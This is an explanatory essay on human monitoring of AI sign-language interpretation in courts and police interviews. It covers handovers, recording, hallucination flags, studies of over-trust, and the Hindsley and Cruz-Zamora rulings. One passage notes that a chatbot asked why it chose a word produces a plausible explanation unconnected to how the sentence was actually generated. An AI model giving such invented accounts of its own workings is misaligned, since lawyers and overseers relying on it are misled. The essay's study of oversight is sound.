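Human interpreters ask a judge's permission before they confer, but a monitor should be able to stop the AI's output first and explain afterwards, because the listener may already be acting on it. She needs a button that blanks the text, mutes any synthetic voice and freezes the avatar.

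Formal permission to interrupt may not be enough if the judge resents interruptions. In NAJIT's *Interpreter's Fatigue*, an interpreter with more than 17 years' experience recalls telling a judge that it was customary to ask for a break when fatigue threatened accuracy. The interpreter thought this might lead to a ban from the judge's courtroom, but worried more about colleagues who keep going without asking for a break. A monitor who depends on the court for her next booking has the same reason to stay quiet. It would help if a separate office hired her and the judge announced at the start that he expected her to interrupt.

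The monitor should correct only the errors that could affect a decision and log the rest. In the rent case, she might say, "The screen says that she paid in April. She signed that she did not." The tenant should then confirm what she meant.

NAJIT also provides an Interpreter Notice of Reservation, a form for interpreters who believe they can no longer interpret accurately and completely. The interpreter writes down the time, the reasons and a recommendation, and the judge has to acknowledge the form on the record and decide what to do. A monitor could use the same form to report that the software is no longer reliable, but the software should stay off while the judge decides.

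A single serious error may justify ending the use of AI, since the monitor may not catch the next one. At the very least, a second serious error in the same conversation should lead to a handover.

### Handing over to an interpreter

Stopping the software is only useful if somebody can take over. Before the conversation starts, the institution should know who that is and how soon they can begin. The handover could then work like this:

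1. The monitor stops the software and says so in both languages. Nobody asks or answers another question, or acts on the last answer.
2. She tells both sides what went wrong. If she can't do this in both languages, everyone waits for the interpreter.
3. The monitor and the two sides find the last exchange that they all agree was right, using the recording if necessary. They treat everything after it as unconfirmed.
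4. The interpreter learns the names, the special vocabulary and the locations that the signer has given to people in the signing space.
5. The official asks the affected questions again in an open form. "Which months did you pay for?" is better than "You didn't pay in April, did you?", which suggests the answer.
6. The record shows the wrong output, the correction, the time and the reason for the handover. The software stays off for the rest of the conversation.

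A monitor who is also a qualified interpreter can take over for a short time if she isn't tired and everybody agrees. For a longer hearing, the court needs a fresh team. If nobody suitable is available, the conversation has to end, and the deaf person shouldn't lose her place in the queue.

### What to record and who may see it

A dispute about an interpretation is hard to settle without a recording. NAJIT's *Team Interpreting* (2016) notes that in human court interpreting there may be no recording to consult if someone challenges what the interpreter said. With software, the institution can record both the original and the interpretation from the start.

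The institution should keep video of the signer's face, hands and signing space, audio of the hearing speakers, and everything the software displayed or spoke, including text it later changed. If an avatar signed, the institution also needs the video the deaf person saw. All of these should share one clock. A short log can record the software version, the monitor's name and hours, and each time she intervened.

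Video of signing is hard to make anonymous. Blurring a witness's face would hide headshakes that a reviewer needs to see. The institution therefore has to protect people mainly by limiting who can watch. The deaf person and anyone she chooses to advise her should have access to her recording. A reviewer needs access too, and in a legal case the other side may have a right to it. The institution should log each viewing.

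The software company shouldn't get the video merely because it wants more training data. The Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation notes that interpreters' codes of conduct require confidentiality and set out how to handle complaints. Those codes don't bind the company, so the contract has to impose similar duties. If the company needs a clip to fix an error, the institution should ask the deaf person separately, and a refusal shouldn't affect her case.

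A sensible default is to keep the recording until the time for an appeal or complaint has passed, and longer if somebody has started one. Deleting it sooner protects privacy but can destroy the only evidence of an error. The deaf person may not discover the error until she discusses the case with a human interpreter months later, so she should get an account of the result in sign language before the time for an appeal or complaint begins. Courts have their own rules about records, and in therapy the client's privacy may be a reason not to record at all.

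### Telling people about an error

If a reviewer finds the April error a week after the judge ordered the tenant to leave, the court should first suspend the order, if it can, and then explain the error to her through a qualified interpreter or a video of a human signer. A letter in English may not help her, and the same avatar should not sign the explanation.

The tenant needs to know what she signed, what the software produced, who relied on it and how to challenge the result. The landlord needs the same facts because the case may reopen. The court should tell both of them even if it believes the decision would have been the same, because it has an interest in believing so and the tenant may know something the reviewer doesn't.

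The same error can affect other hearings besides the tenant's. If the software misses headshakes from one camera angle, the court should look for earlier hearings that used the same camera and software version. If it has deleted the recordings, it can still contact the deaf people involved and offer to go over their evidence again with an interpreter. This could be expensive, which is another reason to begin with a small trial.

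### When the monitor only takes the blame

An institution can appoint a monitor without making anyone safer. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are generally poor at this, and that the policies create a false sense of security which helps agencies justify using faulty systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker. One of his examples is an arrest in Detroit in which police relied on a false facial-recognition match.

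This could easily happen with sign language. A court might appoint a clerk who has passed a basic BSL course to monitor six hearings in one day. At four o'clock she misses a tenant's headshake, and the tenant loses her home. The vendor points out that its software requires human oversight, and the court says that it provided some. The clerk loses her job, but this does not reverse the tenant's eviction.

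Heavy workloads can weaken monitoring. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule". He was discussing decisions to ban email accounts, but the same pressure would affect anyone who has to review a week's recordings by Friday. People may also trust a system more than they should, which makes them slower to question it.

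Green's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of work, and a good sign-language monitor has an advantage over many of the overseers he describes. An official who checks a prediction that someone will commit a crime can't yet know whether it is right. A monitor who knows both languages can compare the signing with the sentence, so she can find errors, though she may still miss some.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed human oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. For AI interpretation, the review should include local deaf people, who would otherwise find out how well the monitoring works only when they already depend on it.

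The court can get some of that evidence by testing the monitor as well as the software. It can stage mock hearings and plant serious errors in the software's output, spaced far enough apart that she can't expect one every few minutes. If she catches 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, because the sample is so small.

Even a monitor who catches 80% of serious errors leaves a lot of risk. If the software makes a serious error in 1% of utterances, she will miss one or two on average in a police interview of 600 utterances. The chance that she misses at least one is about 70%, assuming the errors are independent. If the court accepts that risk in advance, it should also accept responsibility for the errors she misses, and say so in her contract.

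## Flagging doubtful output during a conversation

A monitor who has to follow 600 utterances might miss fewer errors if the software flagged output that may be wrong. It could colour a word on her screen or replay a few seconds of signing.

### Why a model's confidence is a weak warning

The simplest way to flag doubtful output is to use the probabilities that the translation model already produces. Before it writes each word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Software could flag any chosen word whose probability, or confidence, falls below a set level.

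This number can mislead because it combines what the video shows with what usually comes next in English. Suppose a witness signs that she was waiting for the landlord outside the pharmacy, but turns away from the camera as she signs "landlord". The software prints "I was waiting for the bus outside the pharmacy." The number for "bus" can be fairly high with almost no evidence from the video, because people often write about waiting for buses.

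An early mistake can also make later ones look likely. In *Grounding or Guessing?*, Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) fed false opening words to two systems that were translating signed German weather forecasts. In the nine examples published for each system, the one trained without glosses followed the false opening eight times, and the one trained with glosses did so twice. Given the opening "from the", the system trained without glosses wrote that rain and snow in the Alps would ease "from the afternoon hours", although the interpreter in the video had signed that this would happen during the night.

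### Comparing the right video with the wrong one

Hamidullah and colleagues built a flag that tests whether the video made a difference. For each word, it works like this:

1. The model translates the signer's video, and the software notes the probability of the word it chose.
2. The software keeps the preceding words the same, removes the video and notes the probability of that word again.
3. It repeats the test with a video of a different sentence.
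4. It takes the higher of these last two probabilities and compares it with the first.

The comparison uses the higher of the two probabilities because if the word is almost as likely in either test as it was with the right video, that video contributed little.

Suppose "bus" and "pharmacy" in the witness's sentence both have a probability of 0.60 with the right video. Without it, "bus" falls only to 0.55, while "pharmacy" falls to 0.05. A word's log margin is the natural logarithm of its probability with the right video minus the natural logarithm of its probability without it.

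| Word | Right video | Higher of no video and wrong video | Log margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bus" | 0.60 | 0.55 | About 0.09 |
| "pharmacy" | 0.60 | 0.05 | About 2.48 |

The log margin shows that the video made "pharmacy" twelve times as likely but hardly affected "bus", so the monitor should check "bus". A flag based on confidence alone would treat the two words the same.

The full method adds other measures, including how far the model's internal state shifts when the video is removed. It combines them into a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each word or piece of a word. The score for a sentence usually comes from the lowest-scoring tenth of its words, so that a few well-supported words can't hide an invented one.

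Slides by Hamidullah and colleagues for a 2026 conference include an example in which the system produced "I am hoping you are the same" instead of the correct translation, "I think the same about you". "Same" scored 0.92, and the two pieces of "hoping" scored 0.24 and 0.26. "The" scored 0.25, because English grammar requires it whatever the signer does. A screen that coloured every low-scoring word would therefore mark many harmless ones.

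The log margin can also be low for an important word that the software read correctly. If the model gives "bus" a probability of 0.90 without any video, then even a probability of 1 with the video produces a margin of only 0.11.

The flag will miss some errors. If the software reads a regional sign for "six" as "nine", the margin may still be high, because "nine" did come from the video. A missed headshake is worse, because the method scores only the words that appear. If a man signs that he didn't take the money, using a headshake for the "not", and the software prints "I took the money", his hand signs support every printed word and the missing "not" is never scored.

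### How well the method worked

Hamidullah and colleagues tested the method on the German forecasts and on everyday phrases in Chinese Sign Language. They used the translation systems SpaMo, which translates video directly into text, and TwoStream-SLT, which also learned from glosses.

SpaMo achieved the highest accuracy in detecting hallucinated sentences, 97%, on the Chinese phrases. The other three combinations of system and dataset scored between 90% and 96%. To judge these figures, a buyer needs to know what share of sentences counted as hallucinated. If 97% did, a flag that marked every sentence would also be 97% accurate, but it wouldn't help a monitor tell which sentences were hallucinated.

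The researchers don't report that share, but it must have been very high. They labelled a sentence as hallucinated if it contained even one content word, such as a noun or verb, that was missing from the human translation. This rule also covers good paraphrases. For example, TwoStream-SLT translated a forecast of heavy snowfalls spreading as heavy snowfalls developing. The researchers judged this translation correct in meaning, but it would be a hallucination under their rule.

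In a separate test on the Chinese phrases, an average of 53% of the content words in each translation did not appear in the human version, even with the video intact. If each word in a sentence with five content words has a 53% chance of being missing, only about 2% of such sentences will go unlabelled.

The study's average precision scores give another estimate of the share of sentences labelled as hallucinated, because a flag that marked sentences at random would score about the same as that share. With TwoStream-SLT, flags that were only slightly better than random scored about 0.98 on the Chinese phrases and 0.89 on the German forecasts. This suggests that roughly 96% of the Chinese sentences and 85% of the German ones had the label. SpaMo hallucinates more often, so its share was probably higher. The 97% may therefore be no better than marking every sentence.

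A fairer measure is how often a flagging method gives a higher risk score to a sentence with hallucinations than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

| System and videos | Confidence alone | Comparison of videos | Comparison plus confidence and similar measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaMo, Chinese phrases | 0.953 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| SpaMo, German forecasts | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.940 |
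| TwoStream-SLT, Chinese phrases | 0.647 | 0.803 | 0.865 |
| TwoStream-SLT, German forecasts | 0.618 | 0.827 | 0.899 |

Comparing videos helped a lot with TwoStream-SLT. With SpaMo, which is closer to the design of newer systems, confidence alone worked just as well. This weakens the argument against using confidence, although combining the measures gave the best ranking every time. The Chinese figures may also depend on very few sentences. Ranum and colleagues count 1,175 human translations in their test set of these phrases. If Hamidullah and colleagues used the same set and 4% of the sentences were not labelled as hallucinations, the comparison used fewer than 50 sentences without hallucinations.

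The researchers also report a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured rates of hallucination, where 1 would mean the method ranked every sentence correctly. This result again comes from SpaMo on the Chinese phrases, after the researchers fitted a curve to the scores. The correlation was 0.68 for the unfitted scores, and between 0.40 and 0.59 for the other three combinations. The method could help a reviewer decide which recordings to watch first, but it would rank many sentences incorrectly.

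The reliability score also didn't fall steadily as the video got worse. When the researchers dropped 10% of the frames from the forecast videos instead of 1%, average reliability rose from 0.37 to 0.44. At 40% it was 0.39, still higher than at 1%, although the BLEU score had fallen from 23.6 to 16.8. The researchers explain that the score is meant to rank sentences and isn't a probability of error. A court with a poor camera therefore can't reuse a threshold set in the laboratory.

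### What forecasts and everyday phrases leave out

The Chinese collection has 20,654 videos but covers only 2,000 phrases, and like the forecasts, it comes from controlled settings. Neither collection can show whether the flag works when a frightened witness changes her answer halfway through, or points to the location she assigned to her brother ten minutes earlier. They also provide little evidence about dysfluent signing, fingerspelled drug names or a dim interview room, and the test sentences lacked the segmentation errors that live conversation would add.

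The German label covers nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, but not particles. Language software normally treats "nicht" ("not") as a particle. A translation that added or dropped it would probably have kept the same label, so the results provide almost no evidence about negation.

Flagging may also be unreliable for signers who are new to the system. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues retested three other systems on the same two collections with signers who were missing from the training data. On the German forecasts, one system's BLEU score fell from 21.44 to 3.59 and another's from 15.74 to 8.26. Almost everyone who comes to a court is new to its software. A flag tuned on familiar signers could mark nearly everything a new signer signs, or miss kinds of error that were absent from the data used to tune it.

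The method also needs access to the model's probabilities and internal state, which a court can't get from an ordinary app. The vendor would have to build the flagging feature, and the court could then test it on the recordings it made for checking the translations.

### How much work the flags create

Suppose a police interview has 600 utterances, and the software makes an error that changes the meaning in 30 of them (5%). Suppose also that the flag catches 80% of these errors and wrongly marks 10% of the correct output.

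The flag therefore marks 24 of the 30 errors and 57 of the 570 correct utterances. About 30% of the monitor's 81 flags are real errors. If she needs 15 seconds per flag to replay the signing and compare it with the text, checking them all takes about 20 minutes.

In a two-hour interview, that is a flag every minute and a half. If the detective waits each time, the interview takes 20 minutes longer. If he keeps going, about 100 new utterances pass while she is looking at old ones, and at the same error rate about five of the new ones are wrong.

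Moving the threshold changes both the workload and the number of missed errors. The middle row below shows the case just described, and the other rows show plausible results for the same flag at different settings.

| Setting | Errors caught | Correct output wrongly marked | Flags | Real errors among them | Errors missed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags | 60% | 3% | 35 | 18 | 12 | 9 minutes |
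| Middle | 80% | 10% | 81 | 24 | 6 | 20 minutes |
| More flags | 90% | 30% | 198 | 27 | 3 | 50 minutes |

The most sensitive setting catches three more errors than the middle one but adds 114 false alarms. That may be worthwhile for delayed review, when the reviewer can take an extra half hour. In a live interview, a monitor who gets a flag every 36 seconds will probably start dismissing flags without looking.

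The flags also become less useful as the software improves. If it makes errors in only 1% of utterances, the middle setting produces about 64 flags, of which five mark real errors. The monitor does most of the same checking but catches far fewer errors, and after a dozen false alarms in a row she may stop expecting a real error.

One way to prevent harm is to hold back flagged sentences until the monitor approves them. The detective then never sees those errors, and he waits for 81 sentences instead of all 600. But he may assume that every sentence that appears immediately is correct. The court could reduce the waiting by treating a flag on a name, a time or an action as urgent and leaving a flag on "good morning" for later.

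### When people trust the flag too much

The best recent evidence on how people use such warnings comes from written translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to give to a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe. Participants first decided unaided, then decided again after seeing one of four kinds of help:

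- Highlights on the Spanish words that might be wrong left participants 64.7% accurate, which wasn't a significant improvement.
- A short explanation by a language model raised accuracy to 69.3%.
- Back-translation, in which software translated the Spanish back into English, raised it to 71.6%.
- A table with questions about the message, and answers from both the original and the back-translation, raised it to 76.5%.

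The highlights are the closest to a flag on a monitor's screen, and they helped least. Participants couldn't read the words that the software had highlighted. A judge could read a highlighted word in an English sentence but couldn't check it against the signing. Neither can tell whether the flag is right, so an institution should send flags to the monitor first.

Participants who saw the explanations changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation. Yet they rated the explanations just as helpful. Participants were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, although a safety check is meant to catch the bad ones.

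*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 65 doctors who didn't know Chinese decided whether to give patients machine-translated discharge instructions. Some saw an automatic quality label, and others saw a back-translation. The labels improved decisions overall, after allowing for the doctors' confidence, but doctors with back-translations were better at spotting dangerous errors.

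One instruction gave the doses of two antibiotics. Bilingual doctors judged that its translation posed a high clinical risk, but the software labelled it as keeping most of the meaning. Of the doctors who saw the back-translation, 94% correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. For a sentence about a surgeon draining a knee, whose translation got the same label, the figures were 91% and 37%. Of nine translations that could cause moderate or greater harm, the software labelled two as fully consistent with the original.

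The absence of a flag is similar to those reassuring labels. If a monitor starts to assume that unflagged sentences have been checked, she may watch the signing less closely. Nobody seems to have tested this with sign-language monitors, but simple arithmetic is enough to work out when it would matter.

Suppose a monitor working without flags catches 24 of the 30 errors in the police interview. With flags, she catches 95% of the errors they mark. If the flags mark 24 errors, she does better than before as long as she catches more than one in five of the remaining six. If they mark only 12, she has to catch more than 70% of the other 18. Flags that mark most errors can therefore help even if the monitor becomes a little less attentive, but flags that miss many can easily reduce the number she catches.

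Highlights may not help even people experienced in both languages. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 of the 42 professional translators studied corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch for the main comparison. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights from software or from the combined corrections of three other professionals. Neither kind made the translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of those with highlights worked more slowly on medical texts than they later did without them, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds worked faster on social media posts. Highlights based on human corrections differed only modestly from the automatic ones, so greater accuracy alone may not make a flag useful.

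These translators could reread a sentence, which a live monitor can rarely do. So when the court tests its monitor with planted errors, it should run the mock hearings with the flags on and off, and include some errors that the software doesn't flag. If the monitor catches fewer of these unflagged errors when the flags are on, the court should change the display or remove it. Ki and colleagues showed the message "AI did not detect any errors" when their software had nothing to highlight. A court should avoid that wording, because a monitor could easily take it to mean that the interpretation had no errors.

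### Repeating the answer back

A detective can also check a doubtful answer with the person who gave it, but the software may repeat its mistake. Suppose the screen shows "I took the money." The detective asks, "You took the money?", an avatar signs the question, and the man shakes his head. If the software missed a headshake in his first answer, it may miss this one too and print "Yes, I took it," which would make a false confession look more reliable.

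Repeat-back is therefore only as reliable as the way the answer reaches the monitor. She can ask the question in sign language herself and watch the reply. If the man reads English well, he can point to one of two written sentences, "I took it" or "I did not take it". An open question, such as "What happened to the money?", is better still, as it is after a handover.

There seem to be no studies of repeat-back with AI sign-language interpretation. Repeat-back probably works best for names, dates and amounts, which people can write down, and less well for a long description in which the software has lost track of two people's locations.

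### Translating the message back

Back-translation did well in both experiments with written language, and its results are easy to understand. To check an avatar, a clinic could have a second system translate the avatar's signing into English, and the doctor would compare the result with what she said.

Back-translation can hide a mistake as well as reveal one. Suppose a judge says "You do not have to answer", and the avatar omits the headshake. The system that translates the signing back into English may have learned that this warning is common in court and supply the missing "not". The judge sees his own words and is reassured. Mehandru and colleagues note that back-translation mixes errors from both directions and can conceal those that the return step repairs. They describe an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues (2021) in which people tried to book hotel rooms in a language they didn't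 know. Back-translation greatly increased their confidence but didn't improve the translations.

A system from another company would be less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, although both may have been trained on similar footage of television interpreters. If the English comes back with a different date, somebody needs to check the signing. Even if the English comes back unchanged, the signing may still be wrong.

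The table of questions and answers is a promising addition for prepared messages. For a hearing notice, it could list questions about the day, time and courtroom, with the answers from the official letter beside those from the back-translated signing. A clerk could spot a difference in seconds. The table would still depend on the back-translation, so it can't replace the qualified translator's check.

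To check sign-to-text output with a return translation, an avatar would have to sign the English sentence back to the deaf person, who knows best what she meant. If the signing looks wrong, she can't tell whether the fault is in the English or the avatar. The check also takes about as long as the original answer, so it suits a few important sentences and not a whole interview.

### Asking the signer to confirm

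The monitor can settle many flags by replaying the video, and should ask the signer only when the video leaves her unsure. Confirming all 81 flags in the police interview with the signer, at 30 seconds each, would take about 40 minutes. Worse, a witness who has to repeat one answer in every seven or eight may think the detective doesn't believe her and start changing her answers.

The monitor can reduce that risk by explaining that she is asking because of the software. She might sign, "The computer may have got the name wrong. Who were you waiting for?" She shouldn't suggest answers such as "the bus" or "the landlord", since a tired or anxious witness may accept the first one offered. The record should include the original answer, the question and the confirmation, so that a lawyer can later see whether the witness corrected the software or changed her account.

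Some people can't give a useful confirmation, however carefully the monitor asks. A patient in the middle of a psychotic episode may agree with every version, and a child may copy the monitor's signs. A deaf interpreter should take over in those cases.

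## Monitoring in courts and police interviews

An interpreting error in a police interview can matter for years, because lawyers may argue that long about what a deaf suspect said. No case about AI sign-language interpretation seems to have reached a court yet. The closest rulings concern a human interpreter who gave a rights warning in the wrong kind of signing, and a state trooper who relied on Google Translate.

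### The rights warning in State v. Hindsley

In January 1997, police in Stevens Point, Wisconsin, questioned George Hindsley, a deaf man, about the death of his two-year-old son. Before American police question a suspect in custody, they must give him the Miranda warnings. These are that he may stay silent, that prosecutors can use what he says against him, and that he may have a lawyer, whom the state will provide if he can't afford one. He can give up these rights only if he understands them.

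The police brought in Elaine Hernandez, who had earned her interpreting certificate five months earlier and had never interpreted the warnings for a deaf person. A sergeant asked her to stay "as close to an exact interpretation as possible". She signed in an English-based form, although Hindsley's main language was ASL and he read English at a second-grade level when he was about 17.

The Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *State of Wisconsin v. George W. Hindsley* (2000) describes what two experts found when they watched the police video. Hernandez, the interpreter, used a sign for "rights" that Hindsley took to mean "all right". She signed "the choice is yours" as "decide itself", which doesn't convey in ASL that the person has a choice. Her sign for staying silent referred to using one's voice, so a deaf man could easily have missed that the right also covered signing. She voiced his nods as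 "yes", but a nod in ASL can also mean "go ahead" or "I'm waiting for you to explain". When he signed that he was still confused, she didn't always voice it.

The trial court first ruled that Hindsley had validly given up his rights. Two years later it reversed that ruling and excluded his statement, after hearing from the experts, his former teachers and Hernandez, who had since taken legal training and agreed that she hadn't interpreted into ASL. The appeal court upheld the exclusion.

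The court held that Hindsley's statement was still voluntary, because the police had treated him well and hadn't coerced him. American prosecutors can sometimes use a voluntary statement to challenge a defendant who testifies differently at trial, even when they can't use it to prove guilt. The judges left it to higher courts to decide whether good faith could excuse the police, and did not consider whether Hernandez had interpreted the rest of the interview accurately. The decision is a precedent only in Wisconsin, and a year later the state's supreme court was more lenient about the warnings police give before alcohol testing. In a drink-driving case summarised in Wisconsin State Public Defender's *OWI* (2001), a deaf driver argued that he was entitled to an ASL interpreter for those warnings, but the court allowed the test results as evidence because the officers had used reasonable methods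 to convey the warnings.

An avatar that signs English word by word would repeat Hernandez's mistake. Good results on everyday facts wouldn't show that an avatar avoids this mistake. The police confirmed 109 facts from Hindsley's interview, so Hernandez had understood much of what he told her, but the court found that this didn't prove he had understood her. A monitor should therefore ask the suspect to explain each right in his own words, because a nod doesn't show whether he understands it.

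### How one error follows a defendant to trial

Suppose police question a deaf man about a fight with his neighbour. He shifts his posture and gaze to show that he is quoting the neighbour, and signs "I'll kill you." The AI interpreter ignores the shift and prints the words as the deaf man's own. The detective believes he made a threat, and the prosecutor charges him with a more serious offence.

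The man's lawyer reads the English transcript and advises him to plead guilty. If he does, he may have the same trouble as Hindsley, who pleaded guilty and then asked to withdraw the plea because he hadn't fully understood the rights he was giving up. The trial court agreed only after hearing evidence on four separate days.

If the man goes to trial instead, he may have an excellent human interpreter and testify that the neighbour made the threat. In cross-examination, the prosecutor reads from the transcript and asks, "You told the detective you would kill him, didn't you?" His accurate answer makes him appear to have changed his story. A court that uses only qualified interpreters can still convict someone because of software that the police used months earlier.

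A deaf mother in a custody hearing might sign, "If I lose my flat, my son will stay with my sister." ASL can mark the "if" with raised eyebrows alone. If the software misses them and prints "I lost my flat. My son will stay with my sister", the judge may think the mother has no home for her son.

Poor communication access has affected custody cases even where no AI was involved. The National Association of the Deaf's *Communication Access in State and Local Courts* (2008) describes a hard-of-hearing grandmother who couldn't follow a hearing because the court refused her live captions. The state took custody of her grandson. The court later provided captions, and she won custody. Other things may have changed between the hearings, but she could hardly have argued her case without knowing what people were saying.

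### Why the court needs to see the signing

An English transcript of an AI-interpreted interview records the signer's answers only as the software translated them. If the software leaves out that a man was quoting his neighbour, or that a mother raised her eyebrows, the transcript won't show the omission. A lawyer could reread it many times without finding either error, and a second AI system that checks only the English would have the same problem.

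Courts that use human interpreters can lose the original signing too, because a court reporter normally writes down only the spoken English. The National Association of the Deaf, an American civil rights organisation, suggests filming signed testimony so that the court can play it back immediately if an interpreter thinks someone has voiced it wrongly.

A recording still needs expert interpretation, however. In the Hindsley case, the trial court had the video from the beginning but drew the wrong conclusion until experts interpreted it. One of them, Linda Carroll, who is deaf, prepared her own interpretation of the rights warning before reading the police transcript, so its wording couldn't influence her. Anyone who reviews an AI-interpreted interview should do the same.

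The Wisconsin Court of Appeals also relied on a 1996 case in which an officer had warned a suspect in Spanish. The state supreme court held that prosecutors had to produce evidence of the words the officer used, not just his assurance that he had given the warnings. By the same reasoning, a police force that uses an avatar should have to show the judge what the avatar signed.

### Google Translate at a traffic stop

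In September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very limited English, for driving with a suspended registration. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the laptop. The trooper said he asked to search the car and Cruz-Zamora replied "yeah, yeah, go". The trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

In June 2018, the judge in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, excluded drugs found in a car search that a trooper had requested through Google Translate. The app had translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translated back as "Can I find the car?" A professional interpreter who reviewed the video counted nine occasions when Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. The patrol car's camera had recorded his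 answers, but nobody had kept the trooper's typed questions or the Spanish on the screen. The judge couldn't tell what Cruz-Zamora had said "yes" to, so the prosecution had failed to prove consent.

The prosecution argued that the trooper had reasonably trusted Google. The judge thought it might be reasonable to use the service to ask for a name or destination, but not to get consent for a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when better ways of translating were available. Police stations need a similar distinction for sign-language software. While waiting for an interpreter, an officer might use it to ask a deaf man whether he is hurt, but shouldn't use it to ask what happened.

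Other judges don't have to follow this ruling, and it concerned written Spanish. A federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result in 2017, in a case where the officer's Spanish question was almost the same. But that officer had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver opened the trunk. *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, treated the reliability of such consent as a question that was starting to appear in search cases.

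The Kansas trooper felt Cruz-Zamora's answers were "appropriate" to his questions. An officer reading an AI interpreter's English may also find the answers appropriate, because the software tends to produce a sentence that fits the question.

### Qualifications, oaths and complaints

Interpreters in American federal courts must be qualified and swear or affirm that they will translate truly. States add their own rules. In Georgia, only licensed interpreters may normally work in court, according to *The Law on Sign Language Interpreters for Participants in Court Proceedings*, the Judicial Council of Georgia's guide for judges. The guide suggests that a judge who is unsure about an interpreter ask about her certificates, training and the kinds of legal proceedings she has interpreted. The interpreter then swears to interpret accurately to the best of her ability. A deaf person can give up the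 right to an interpreter only in writing and with the court's approval. If the court fails to appoint a qualified interpreter, an appeal court can overturn the result.

Software can't take an oath or be punished for breaking one. A court could swear in the monitor, but it should be clear about what she is promising. She can promise to compare the signing with the output and report every serious error she sees, but not that the software's interpretation is accurate, because she will miss some errors.

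The European Union's Directive 2010/64 gives suspects and defendants in criminal cases a right to free interpretation during police questioning and court hearings. The right includes help for people with hearing impairments, but it doesn't cover ordinary custody disputes. The interpretation must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, so that suspects know the case against them and can defend themselves, and they must be able to complain if it isn't. Member states must record that an interpreter took part and must try to set up registers of qualified, independent interpreters. The directive allows interpreting by video link or telephone unless fairness requires the interpreter to be in the room.

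The directive does not expressly prohibit AI interpretation, but a police force that used it would have trouble showing that the quality was good enough without testing it on signers similar to the suspect. The right to complain is of little use to a suspect who never discovers the error, so the suspect's lawyer needs the video and an independent interpreter to review it.

### Whether a lawyer can question the software

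A lawyer can question a human interpreter in court. Hernandez, the interpreter in the Hindsley case, testified at three hearings. She admitted that she might have voiced nods as "yes" and that her spoken "uh-huh" hadn't distinguished "I understand" from "keep talking". Her answers helped the court see that its first ruling was wrong.

A lawyer could ask an AI system why it chose a word, but the reply would be of little value. Ordinary translation software keeps no record of this. If it includes a chatbot, the chatbot will generate a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how the system produced the sentence.

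Prosecutors in the Kansas case argued that a human interpreter isn't so different, since an officer who speaks no Spanish can't judge her accuracy either. That is true at the roadside, but an interpreter who saw that the driver was confused could have rephrased the question, and a lawyer could have asked her about it later.

Software does have one advantage over a human interpreter, whose original performance no one can rerun. If the police keep the video and the exact version of the software, an expert can run the interview again and see whether the same sentence comes out. The expert can also change one thing at a time, for example by testing a clip with and without the headshake. These tests require the vendor to preserve old versions and open them to the defence, which a company may resist on the ground that its model is a trade secret.

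The simplest solution is for the court to refuse to treat AI output as evidence of what someone signed. If the words matter, a qualified interpreter can translate the video and answer questions about the translation. The AI text would still be evidence of what the detective read on the screen, which may explain why he asked his next question.

### Pausing after each answer

Debra Russell, a Canadian interpreter and researcher, compared simultaneous and consecutive interpreting between ASL and English in mock trials. Consecutive interpreting, in which the witness pauses for the interpreter, was more accurate. A likely reason is that the interpreter sees the whole thought before she has to put it into words.

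Pauses may also help AI interpretation, though Russell's experiment involved only human interpreters. A pause after a complete answer gives live software a clearer place to end the sentence and gives the monitor time to compare that sentence with the signing.

A ten-second pause after each of 40 answers would add less than seven minutes to a short hearing, but the same pause after each of 600 utterances would add an hour and 40 minutes to a police interview. With a delay that long, it makes more sense to book an interpreter.

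The judge should let the witness finish before pausing. Stopping her after every sentence may make her lose track of what she was saying or where she placed people in the signing space. Lawyers may complain that pauses give a witness time to prepare her next answer in cross-examination. The same complaint applies to a human interpreter working consecutively, so it isn't a good reason to rush the software.

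### How remote interpreting became routine in Minnesota

Courts already have experience with video interpreting, a substitute for in-person interpreting that was supposed to suit only some hearings. Minnesota published guidance for judges on its use in 2013. The state's district courts now rarely give deaf people an interpreter in the room, according to Faber's *When Accomodation Bars Access to Justice* (2025).

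The COVID-19 pandemic pushed almost all hearings onto video. Many later moved back to the courthouse, but the interpreter often stayed on video. Minnesota's policy requires certain criminal, civil and family hearings to take place in person, but lets the judge decide whether the interpreter may work remotely. A deaf father can therefore be in a courtroom with the judge, the lawyers and his former wife while his interpreter appears on a screen.

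In its *Position Statement on Video Remote Interpreting in Courts and Legal Settings* (2022), the National Association of the Deaf objects that most judges don't know ASL and so can't tell whether the interpreting works. It wants the court to stop using video as soon as the deaf person or the interpreter says it isn't working. Drawing on guidance from Minnesota and California, it would limit remote interpreting mainly to short, simple events without testimony, and it advises against using it for children, people with mental impairments and anyone who needs a deaf interpreter.

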